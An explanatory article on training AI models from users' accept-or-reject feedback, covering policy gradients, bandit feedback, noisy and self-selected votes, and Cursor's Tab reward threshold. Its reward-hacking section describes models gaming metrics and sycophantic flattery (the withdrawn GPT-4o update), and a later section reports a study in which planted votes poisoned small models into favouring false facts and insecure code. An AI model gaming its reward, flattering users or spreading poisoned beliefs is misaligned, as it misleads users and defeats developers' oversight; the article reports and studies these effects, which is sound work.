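# Training AI on users' accept-or-reject feedback: credit assignment and reward hacking

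## Accept, reject and the basics of learning from reward

Training on binary user feedback means using yes-or-no signals from users to improve an AI model. The models are mostly language models, programs that write text or code one small piece (a token) at a time. Users accept or ignore a code suggestion, press a thumbs-down, or leave a heart on a reply. They give some of these signals on purpose and many more in passing while working. A developer can turn each signal into a number and adjust the model so that the numbers rise on average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things and learns from how well they went.

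Code editors offer the simplest case of accept-or-reject feedback. When a programmer pauses, the editor shows the model's guess at the next edit in grey. Pressing Tab applies the edit, and continuing to type makes it disappear. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system in which a plugin turns this behaviour into data with a blunt rule. The plugin counts a Tab as acceptance, and counts any other edit, or ten seconds without a Tab, as rejection.

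### From keypress to update

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Here the state is the code on the screen and the cursor position, and the action is the edit. The policy might give one edit a probability of 60 per cent, another 5 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of others. The editor samples one edit according to these probabilities and shows it.

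The reward is the number that training assigns to that edit: say 1 if the programmer accepts and 0 if not. Taken raw, it is a poor guide. After half of an obvious line almost any completion gets a Tab, and at the top of an empty file almost none does, so a 1 may reflect the moment more than the edit. Training therefore subtracts a baseline b, the reward expected in that situation, and what remains is the advantage:

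A = r − b

Suppose programmers in some situation accept 30 per cent of the edits their editor shows them. An accepted edit then has an advantage of 0.7 and an ignored one an advantage of −0.3. If they accept 90 per cent, an accepted edit has an advantage of only 0.1 and an ignored one an advantage of −0.9.

A policy-gradient method uses the advantage to change the model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils the whole family down to one expression:

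Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the last term is the direction in which to nudge them to make action a more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. (Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a bonus paid to every output alike cannot make them all more likely, and on average it cancels out. What the baseline does is cut the noise, which matters a good deal when every reward is a 0 or a 1.)

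A model writes an edit token by token, and a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes changes over many steps, may take hundreds of actions before anyone judges the result. The full sequence of alternating states and actions is called a trajectory. Lambert describes two ways to treat it. A developer can count each token as an action with its own advantage, which requires estimating how good the state was at each point. Or the developer can count the whole output as one action and give every token the same advantage. The second method is simpler and suits a signal that arrives once, at the end.

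The policy-gradient expression holds only for on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the model. An update changes the model's output probabilities, so feedback collected before the update becomes off-policy. Developers can still use this data if they weight each example by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was, but when the two versions differ greatly, the weights can cause destructively large updates. Lambert notes that in practice most systems tolerate slightly stale data. For user feedback, staying on-policy means shipping the new model to customers and waiting for them to react. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours for the autocomplete model of the code editor Cursor.

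RLinf's system trains directly on the Tab press. Often, though, developers have far more outputs to score than verdicts from people, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on Meta's chatbot, used one reward model that predicted whether users would put a heart on a reply, alongside another that learned from paid annotators' choices between two replies.

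A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what it learned from, and a policy under pressure to score well tends to wander off. KL divergence measures how far it has wandered from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training:

KL = average of log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s), over outputs of the trained model

If the trained model gives an edit a probability of 50 per cent and the reference gave it 5 per cent, that edit enters the average as log 10, about 2.3. If the two models are identical, the average is zero. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this average from the reward to discourage the trained model from moving towards outputs that the reference considered unlikely. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which training continues after a rising measured reward has stopped meaning a better model. According to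 Lambert, extreme over-optimisation produces repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but arrives at badly wrong answers.

### Bandit feedback

When the programmer ignores an edit, the developer learns that this edit failed at this moment, but not what would have succeeded. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who plays one slot machine sees what it pays but not what the others would have paid. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) defines it as partial information about a single prediction and compares it to online advertising, where the most anyone can expect is a click on the displayed ad.

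Machine translation researchers faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) asked competitors to train systems from a quality score for one proposed translation at a time, and noted that the score could be as simple as accept or reject. It also suggested inferring the score from behaviour, with copying and pasting a translation counted as approval and correcting it as disapproval. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) explains that the model receives a rating of its translation but no information about where the mistakes are or what a correct translation looks like. A user's correction contains both, but a system that records only that a correction was made discards them.

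The model therefore has to experiment on its users. Suppose it always shows edit A, which programmers accept 40 per cent of the time, and never edit B, which they would accept 70 per cent of the time. Feedback on A can't reveal that B is better. Policy-gradient training draws outputs at random, so B sometimes appears and becomes more likely when programmers accept it. But if the policy gives B one chance in a hundred thousand, B will take a long time to appear, and every rejected edit in the meantime interrupts somebody's work.

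The baseline is also harder to estimate. In a popular method that Lambert describes, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. But a programmer at work sees only one edit, in a file that will soon change, so there are no other answers to average over. The model's developer has to estimate the expected reward from other situations that look similar.

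### Users, paid raters and tests

The established way to get reward from people is pairwise comparison, in which a paid rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A user who presses Tab to accept a suggestion never sees an alternative to compare it with. Still, as Lambert points out, the output a rater chooses is often only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

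Accepting a single output signals roughly that it was good enough, but people differ over what counts as enough. One programmer accepts anything that saves a few keystrokes, while another accepts only what they would have typed themselves. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) compares thumbs ratings with side-by-side comparisons for picking the best items from a large pool. Thumbs ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and a few of them are enough to estimate an item's quality roughly. However, they are bad at separating items of similar quality, and a thumbs-up may not mean the same thing from one person as from another. Comparing two edits side by side removes the effect of differing strictness, because each person applies one standard to both.

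Because of that difference, ratings require more questions than comparisons even under ideal conditions. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) considers users who agree on the order of quality and never make a mistake, but have different thresholds for a yes. Each new user has to answer some questions to reveal their threshold before further answers help with the ranking. Ratings can produce a coarse ranking with fairly few questions, but not a fine one. Goldberger and Rudi therefore recommend using ratings early on to find the contenders and comparisons later to put them in order.

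Comparisons are expensive to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the late ones. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) adds that the cost is especially burdensome as models move into specialised work, presumably because the raters must then be specialists too.

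An automatic test needs no rater. In programming it is typically a unit test, a short program that runs the new code and checks the result. A training task consists of an instruction and a grader, and usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Once the task exists, each further verdict takes only computing time. The model can attempt the same task 64 or 128 times and get a verdict on every attempt, so the developer sees how the alternatives fared and has a baseline without extra work.

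Passing a test shows that the code satisfied the test, which covers only part of what people want from code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap on a well-known set of programming tasks, using models from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the change broke something else or did not fix the problem. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. They had to work without some of their usual automated checks, which may explain part of this, but the result suggests that even experts who read the code with care can be inconsistent in what they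 accept. METR corrected its headline figure for this noise.

Tests can also misjudge code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in another programming benchmark were broken. Some tests failed working solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Benchmarks are meant to measure models rather than train them, but many training tasks use the same kind of grader.

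A programmer's decision to press Tab and accept a suggestion can in principle reflect everything that a test leaves out, including whether the code is readable, whether it suits the rest of the project, and whether anyone wanted it in the first place. But the decision is recorded as a single bit, and the programmer may barely have looked at the code.

Developers still want this data. It is plentiful, with over 400 million requests a day to Cursor's autocomplete model by Jackson and colleagues' count, and it costs almost nothing to collect because users produce it by using the product. It also comes from the product's actual users, working on their own problems. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this last point about Cursor's coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier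 to simulate than its user.

### Credit assignment and reward hacking

Credit assignment means working out which words, actions or turns caused a good or bad verdict. A turn is one message or block of actions by the model between two messages from the user. A rejected edit of twenty lines may contain nineteen good lines and one wrong variable name. If every token gets the same advantage, training makes all twenty lines less likely. Over many edits the damage partly averages out, because the good lines also appear in edits that people accept and the wrong name rarely does. But this averaging requires more data as outputs grow longer. According to a trade-press report, Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, Cursor has named this as a difficulty in training Composer, where a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

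Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the purpose behind the reward. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the equivalent in AI training as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In an example from Jackson and colleagues' account of Composer, a model might split code into artificially small functions because a metric penalises complexity. The policy-gradient expression contains the advantage but not the reason for it, so training reinforces a trick exactly as it reinforces good work.

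More feedback therefore helps with credit assignment but does not by itself reduce reward hacking. It may even speed up reward hacking, since a model can learn to exploit a consistent flaw in the reward as easily as it learns the intended behavior. Barber and Denain's interviewees, whose rewards come mostly from automatic graders, consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. When the reward comes from users, a model can exploit the system that collects and scores their clicks, or it can influence the users themselves. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

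## What a click does and does not record

A Tab press, a thumbs-up and a heart can all become a 1 in a training set, although people produce them at different moments and for different reasons. The zeros are even more mixed, since some come from users who read the output and disliked it and others from users who weren't looking at it.

### Six signals

| Signal | What counts as yes | What counts as no | When it arrives |
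|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | Pressing Tab or an accept button | Typing on, letting time run out, or pressing a reject button | Seconds, or minutes for a large change |
| Code still there later | The code survives to a later check | The programmer has deleted or rewritten it | Minutes to months |
| Thumbs | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Soon after the reply, if at all |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or similar | Usually just the absence of one | Soon after the reply, if at all |
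| Regenerated answer | Leaving the first answer alone | Asking for another version | Seconds to minutes |
| Continued conversation | Writing again, or coming back another day | Leaving, complaining or repeating the question | The next message, or days later |

Few of these signals let users reject as deliberately as they accept. The exceptions include the thumbs-down and the reject option in Cursor's chat and agent modes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how Cursor highlights the proposed changes in the file and the user accepts or rejects them. Meta's chatbot has a heart, and users who gave one tended to come back, but it has no opposite, so a missing heart has to count as a rejection. Regeneration lacks a clear way to accept. Asking for a second version suggests that the first fell short or that the user was curious,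 but leaving the first alone is little evidence that the user liked it.

A continued conversation is the hardest signal to interpret, since people write again both when an answer was useful and when it was wrong. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, identifies cases of dissatisfaction using rules drawn from the turns around explicit dislikes. The rules flag a follow-up that comes too quickly for the user to have taken in the reply, contains a stock phrase of complaint, or nearly repeats the previous question. A language model then checks the matches.

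### Silence as rejection

Autocomplete produces far more rejections than acceptances, and hardly any of the rejections are deliberate. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) analysed logs from 535 programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that shows suggestions in grey text, much as Cursor does. The programmers accepted about a fifth of some 169,000 suggestions. Copilot logged a rejection whenever they kept typing instead of accepting a suggestion.

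RLinf's open-source system adds the ten-second limit. If a programmer takes eleven seconds to check a long suggestion, the training data record it as rejected. RLinf's published results used scores from an AI judge instead of real programmers, so they don't show how often the rule records a rejection for a suggestion the programmer wanted.

There is a respectable reason to charge the model something for a suggestion that the user ignores, which is that the suggestion took up attention. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, put a price on this for ordinary typing. If the system shows nothing, the reward is zero. If it shows a suggestion of L characters, the reward is

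accepted: (1 − α)·L − β

ignored: −α·L − β

Here α is the time it takes to read one character and β the time it takes to move the eyes, both as fractions of the time it takes to type a character. With the default values (α about 0.08, β about 0.12), a ten-character suggestion gets a reward of about 9.1 if the user accepts it and about −0.9 if not. The penalty is small because looking at an unwanted suggestion wastes little time. In a test with nine people, it wasted even less than the defaults assume. Looking at a suggestion delayed them by about 10 milliseconds when it matched what they were typing and 50 milliseconds when it didn't, regardless of its length.

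The penalty therefore makes sense as a way to account for interrupting the user. It measures the quality of a suggestion only for what Chitnis and colleagues call an idealised user, who accepts a suggestion exactly when it matches what they were about to type. Real programmers often behave differently. Mozannar and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from Copilot's logs whether a programmer was checking the suggestion, thinking, or reading documentation. In a smaller study, they had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing, choosing from twelve activities. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9 per cent of the time without these labels and 83.6 per cent of the time with them. Acceptance may look like a judgement of the code, but it depends in good part on what the programmer was doing.

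Whether a suggestion is accepted also depends partly on who the programmer is. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer or project had a history of accepting more, and when the developer was running an older version of the editor. A baseline can subtract the effect of such differences if they are logged, but it can't do this for the programmer's attention, which the log doesn't contain.

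One remedy is to allow a third label, "unclear", alongside accept and reject. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learns from its users as they use it. The system first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict, and scores it only if it is. Silence, sarcasm, hedging, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result all count as unclear. This discards a lot of data, but it avoids training the model on rejections that never happened.

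### Who votes

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes avoid the timeout problem, because a developer can treat no vote as no information, but hardly anyone votes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding chat at Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found votes on under 2 per cent of reports from a set of AI research tools, and used clicks on links to measure success instead. Users clicked links in at least 15 per cent of one tool's reports, and those who did were more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs-up.

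Self-selection among voters is a larger problem than the scarcity of votes, which alone would only mean waiting longer to collect enough. A user votes only after noticing how good or bad the output is, forming a judgement, and deciding that voting is worth the effort.

Users can fail to give feedback for several reasons. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists verifiability among four barriers to giving feedback. A user who can't check an answer has little to report. Even a user with a firm opinion may not find the button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed feedback tools in 32 AI products and found that they were often hard to find and used unclear terms, with little thought for what users would gain from giving feedback.

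Missing votes distort feedback mainly when good and bad answers lose voters at different rates. Suppose a developer shows each of two answers to 1,000 users. Answer A helps 900 of them. Of those, 1 per cent vote up, while 10 per cent of the other 100 vote down. Answer B helps only 600, but it is charming, so 5 per cent of those vote up. Its failures are hard to spot, so only 2 per cent of the other 400 vote down. Answer A therefore gets 9 upvotes and 10 downvotes, while answer B gets 30 upvotes and 8 downvotes.

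| | Users helped | Votes up | Votes down | Positive share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 900 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Answer B | 600 | 30 | 8 | 79% |

B, the worse answer, scores much higher than A. Counting the votes differently would not change the order, because B has both more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Collecting more votes would not help either, since a million users of each answer would produce the same percentages with greater confidence.

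To see where the reversal comes from, write q for the share of users an answer helps, u for the chance that a helped user votes up, and d for the chance that an unhelped user votes down. Then

votes up / votes down = [q / (1 − q)] × (u / d)

The first factor is quality and the second is voting behaviour. A scores six times higher than B on quality (9 against 1.5), but B scores 25 times higher on voting behaviour (2.5 against 0.1), which outweighs A's lead. A developer sees only the product of the two factors. Separating them requires finding out what the users who didn't vote thought, for instance by asking a random sample of them.

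These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that unnoticed failures do escape the thumbs-down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for signs that it had distorted users' beliefs or led them to act against their own values. Where users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up was above average. Where they had acted on the assistant's advice or wording and then regretted it, the share was well below. The likeliest explanation is that people who regret something know that it went wrong. (Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better one.)

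Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the people who vote may change over time. As models improve, people have fewer obvious failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the votes. A change in the approval rate may therefore reflect a change in who is voting.

### Votes that come out wrong

Even the people who do vote sometimes give the wrong answer: they misread the output, press the wrong button, or judge something other than what the developer had in mind. The simplest model of this treats each vote as a correct verdict that flips with a fixed probability ε. If an output deserves a yes from a share p of users, the share the developer sees is

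observed = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p

With ε at 20 per cent, an output that deserves 90 per cent gets 74 per cent, and one that deserves 60 per cent gets 56 per cent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the developer needs more votes to detect it, but the better output still scores higher. This is true for any ε below one half. At one half, every output gets 50 per cent, so the votes can't show which is better.

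This is the optimistic case, and timeouts don't fit it. They turn many yeses into noes and almost no noes into yeses, so the model needs two probabilities, e₁ for a yes that becomes a no and e₀ for the opposite:

observed = p·(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)·e₀

If the error rates e₁ and e₀ are the same for every output and add up to less than one, the records still rank outputs correctly. But the rates can differ between outputs. Suppose programmers would want a certain long suggestion 70 per cent of the time and a certain short one 50 per cent. The long one takes longer to read, so the timeout records 40 per cent of its yeses as noes, compared with 5 per cent for the short one. The long suggestion is then recorded as accepted 42 per cent of the time and the short one 47.5 per cent. A model trained on these records learns to prefer the short one, no matter how many records it gets.

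The most discouraging evidence about noise in real votes predates chatbots. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used about 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. Kreutzer and colleagues note that the picture, the product or the purchase itself could have affected the shoppers' ratings. However, the experts also agreed poorly with one another, so their ratings were an imperfect standard for judging the shoppers'.

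A translation model that learned from the star ratings did no better than one that learned from the same ratings shuffled at random. Training only on five-star translations helped, but so did training on a random selection of the same size, which suggests that the model benefited from seeing product titles and that the stars added almost nothing.

Search behaviour worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using words from the shopper's query. Overlap with the search words was about 68 per cent, up from about 63 per cent when the model trained on the same translations without this reward, while the standard measure of translation quality barely changed. The click mostly served to pick out relevant titles, while the useful information was in the query, which a yes-or-no record would have left out.

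The evidence from chat logs is more mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in users' follow-up messages across two large public collections of conversations. Turning these messages into labels introduces errors. The language model they used to label them as praise, complaint or neither matched human annotators on only 55 per cent of turns. Praise tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average, and in one collection many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules. A "good answer" label was therefore sometimes accurate about what the user wanted but a very poor guide to what the developer wanted.

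When Liu and colleagues trained small models towards the praised replies and away from the others, the results depended on the model, the data and the test. One model's score rose from 3.1 to 5.1 on a benchmark of short questions, while another's fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on one of harder questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the pessimistic reading. In their experiments, complaints helped models fix the faults that users had raised, but AI judges often preferred the version that left the fault in, so studies relying on such judges would miss the benefit. This is a fair objection to some of the earlier evidence, but it is weaker support for thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-down doesn't describe the fault as a written complaint usually does.

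Their data also show that even careful feedback can cause errors, because a complaint may apply only to the user who made it. An AI filter judged that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of the decisions they checked. For example, one user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. The objection correctly records what that person wanted, but training on it would give the next person a vegan recipe they never asked for.

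### Acceptance and lasting use

Pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion is often the quickest way to inspect it properly, because the programmer can then run, change or delete the code in the file. An acceptance may therefore mean only that the programmer wanted to examine the suggestion.

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked edits to 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. Developers abandoned 31 per cent of the completions within 15 minutes. They mostly kept a completion nearly whole or removed it, and seldom put much work into repairs. The study covers only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, from a pool of 4,110 developers, so the 31 per cent may not hold for accepted completions in general.

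Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed sessions in which programmers worked on short lab tasks. The programmers discarded 62.2 per cent of the autocomplete passages they had accepted, and only 13.7 per cent survived intact to the end. In a separate set of writing sessions, people kept 92.8 per cent of the characters that the AI had contributed. The measures differ (passages versus characters), as do the people and the tasks. Still, Davalos and Zhang offer a plausible reason for part of the gap. Code has to run, which exposes its faults, but nothing forces a writer to reread a passable sentence. If so, an accepted paragraph that stays in the document is weaker evidence of quality than an accepted function that stays in the program.

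Checking later whether the code is still there corrects for hasty acceptances but introduces other errors. Code can survive because nobody reopened the file, or disappear because the programmer changed the plan or had used it as a first draft. Liang and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the edits they recorded changed what the code did, and some of those must reflect new ideas rather than faults in the suggestion.

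Waiting also delays the feedback used for training. A check after 15 minutes would fit inside the two-hour training cycle that Cursor reports for its autocomplete model. Waiting a month would catch more of the failures, but by then the developer would have replaced the model that wrote the code many times.

### Voting to change the model

Users can also cast wrong votes deliberately, to change what the model tells other people. These votes don't cancel out as random errors tend to, because they all push in the same direction.

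In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could plant content in a model using only ordinary prompts and votes. They trained small open models on simulated feedback logs that mixed such a user's votes with ordinary ones. A few hundred planted votes were enough to make a model favour false statements in multiple-choice tests, including claims about an animal that doesn't exist. Adding many more ordinary votes did little to weaken the effect. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the effect.

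The effect was much weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. At the dataset sizes Hillel and colleagues mainly tested, false facts did not carry over into open answers. When planted votes made up half of a dataset of 10,000, the false facts appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure coding habits carried over more readily, perhaps because the model already knew the insecure pattern and only had to learn to prefer it. The trained models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the researchers did not test any commercial products, whose developers may screen votes before training on them.

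## Turning accepts and rejects directly into rewards

Cursor trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on this imperfect feedback with no reward model in between. The version released in September 2025 is one of the few commercial cases that a developer has publicly described. Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it has to decide what to suggest and whether to suggest anything. The second decision matters because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, even a model with perfect knowledge of the code often can't tell what its user will do next.

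### A reward with a threshold

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer's chance of accepting it is above some target t. It can set the rewards like this:

accepted: 1 − t

rejected: −t

nothing shown: 0

If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above t. Jackson and colleagues use t = 0.25 as their example, so an accept earns 0.75 and a reject earns −0.25. If a suggestion has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so Tab should show it. At 10 per cent, the expected reward falls to 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, and Tab should show nothing.

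The policy assigns a probability to showing nothing, as it does to any other output, and showing nothing always earns 0. Training makes suggestions more likely where they earn more than 0 on average, and makes showing nothing more likely where they earn less. Tab therefore never has to output p. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab learns to represent the chance of acceptance internally, or at least whether it exceeds 25 per cent, but the method doesn't require them to find this representation.

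GitHub Copilot used a separate filter instead. Thakkar took apart the Copilot extension in *Copilot Internals* and found a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of 11 features into a score between 0 and 1. The features include the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion. If the score is below 0.15, the extension doesn't send the request to the model. An opening bracket before the cursor raises the score and a closing one lowers it, which makes sense because code after a closing bracket is more likely to be complete. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) list the weights from a June 2022 version in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*. The outcome of the previous suggestion has a weight of 0.997, enough to multiply the odds by about 2.7. GitHub hasn't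 said what it trained the score to predict, though Jackson and colleagues guess that it was acceptance.

The filter judges whether to offer a suggestion from a few crude facts, without seeing the suggestion, while Tab can use everything it has learned about code. But the filter needs little compute and can avoid running the large model, whereas Tab has to run even to decide to stay silent. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in JetBrains code editors, only 31 per cent of generated completions reach the screen and programmers accept only 31 per cent of those, so about nine in ten completions use compute without being accepted. A developer can also change a filter's cut-off by editing one number, while changing t means training the model again.

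Neither 15 nor 25 per cent follows from any theory, although Mozannar and colleagues worked out what the threshold should be if the aim is to save time:

threshold = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to fix it after accepting)

If checking takes 2 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 12 and fixing an accepted suggestion takes 4, the threshold is 2 / 8, or 25 per cent. If accepting would save 40 seconds instead of 8, the threshold drops to 5 per cent. So a long, useful suggestion can be worth showing even when it will probably be rejected. These times are hard to know, so a fixed t is a practical substitute. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from Copilot's logs, and their best model explained only 13 per cent of the variation.

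### Deriving the policy gradient

Training has to change the model's weights θ so that the average reward rises. In a given situation s, that average is

J = Σ π(a | s) · r(a)

The sum runs over every possible output a, including silence, and r(a) is the average reward for that output. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights to raise J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, because a programmer's reaction to a given edit is the same whichever model wrote it. Therefore

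∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π(a | s)

Nobody can compute this sum, since it would mean trying every possible edit on the programmer. But by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced with π · ∇ log π:

∇J = Σ π(a | s) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Each term is now weighted by the model's own probability, so the sum is an average over the outputs the model produces. Cursor can estimate this average by letting Tab make suggestions as usual, multiplying each reward by ∇ log π for that suggestion, and averaging the results. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged and gives the expression in Lambert's textbook, which uses the advantage A.

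A stripped-down case shows the effect on silence. Suppose Tab has a single candidate edit, shows it with probability q, and otherwise shows nothing. If one adjustable number sets q through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, the gradient for that number is

q(1 − q)(p − t)

The sign depends only on whether p is above t. Training therefore pushes q in the right direction even though p is not part of the model and affects training only through how often programmers press Tab.

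Editing is a sequence in which one suggestion changes the file and so affects the next. Lambert derives the same result for whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the world's responses, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world's responses don't contain θ, so they vanish from the gradient. Cursor therefore doesn't need a mathematical model of how programmers behave, but it does need a reward that counts what happens later in the sequence. The reward it uses accounts for Tab jumping to another place in the code and making further suggestions there.

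### Fresh and stale clicks

The method needs on-policy data because the final formula averages over the current model's probabilities, while older logs reflect those of an earlier model. If the old model showed edit A nine times as often as edit B, the logs contain nine times as many reactions to A, even when the new model shows the two equally often.

The usual correction for stale data, called importance weighting, multiplies each logged example by

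w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The old probabilities cancel, and on average the estimate is right. For any single batch of data, however, it can be far off.

Suppose the old model chose edit A 99 per cent of the time and edit B 1 per cent, while the new one chooses each half the time. Among 1,000 logged suggestions, about 10 are B, and each of those counts 50 times. Each of the other 990 counts about half. Half of the total weight therefore rests on ten keypresses, and if two of those programmers were distracted, the estimate for B is badly wrong. The weights always average 1, but their variance is

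Σ π_new(a | s)² / π_old(a | s) − 1

which grows without limit as the old model's probability shrinks for outputs that the new model favours. Here it is about 24. By a standard rule of thumb, which divides the number of records by one plus this variance, the 1,000 old records are worth about 40 fresh ones.

Long outputs make this worse because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the new model is 5 per cent more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 100-token edit, the whole edit gets a weight of about 130. A common remedy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much any example can contribute. Lambert explains that once an update has moved an output's probability in the desired direction by more than a set margin, that output stops affecting the gradient. This keeps training stable but discards some evidence, sometimes about rare but important tokens.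 No weighting scheme helps with an edit that the old model never produced, because the logs contain no example of it.

Cursor collects new data quickly. If its 400 million daily requests were spread evenly, each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours would include 25 to 33 million, although only some requests lead to a visible suggestion.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepts

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer. To use invented numbers, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. The number they ignored would fall from 700 to 487.

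This calculation assumes that similar programmers did similar work with both models and gave both the same number of chances to make a suggestion. The last assumption can fail because people change their behaviour when suggestions change. When JetBrains tested a model that blocked about 20 per cent of completion requests, completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 per cent. De Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users interacting differently and creating more opportunities for completions. If Cursor's figure means 28 percentage points instead, accepted suggestions would have risen by about half from the same starting point.

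Jackson and colleagues don't give the original accept rate, the number of users or a margin of error. They also don't report how long the suggestions were before and after, or how much of the accepted code users kept. Without the lengths, we can't tell whether the same number of accepts means users got more help or less.

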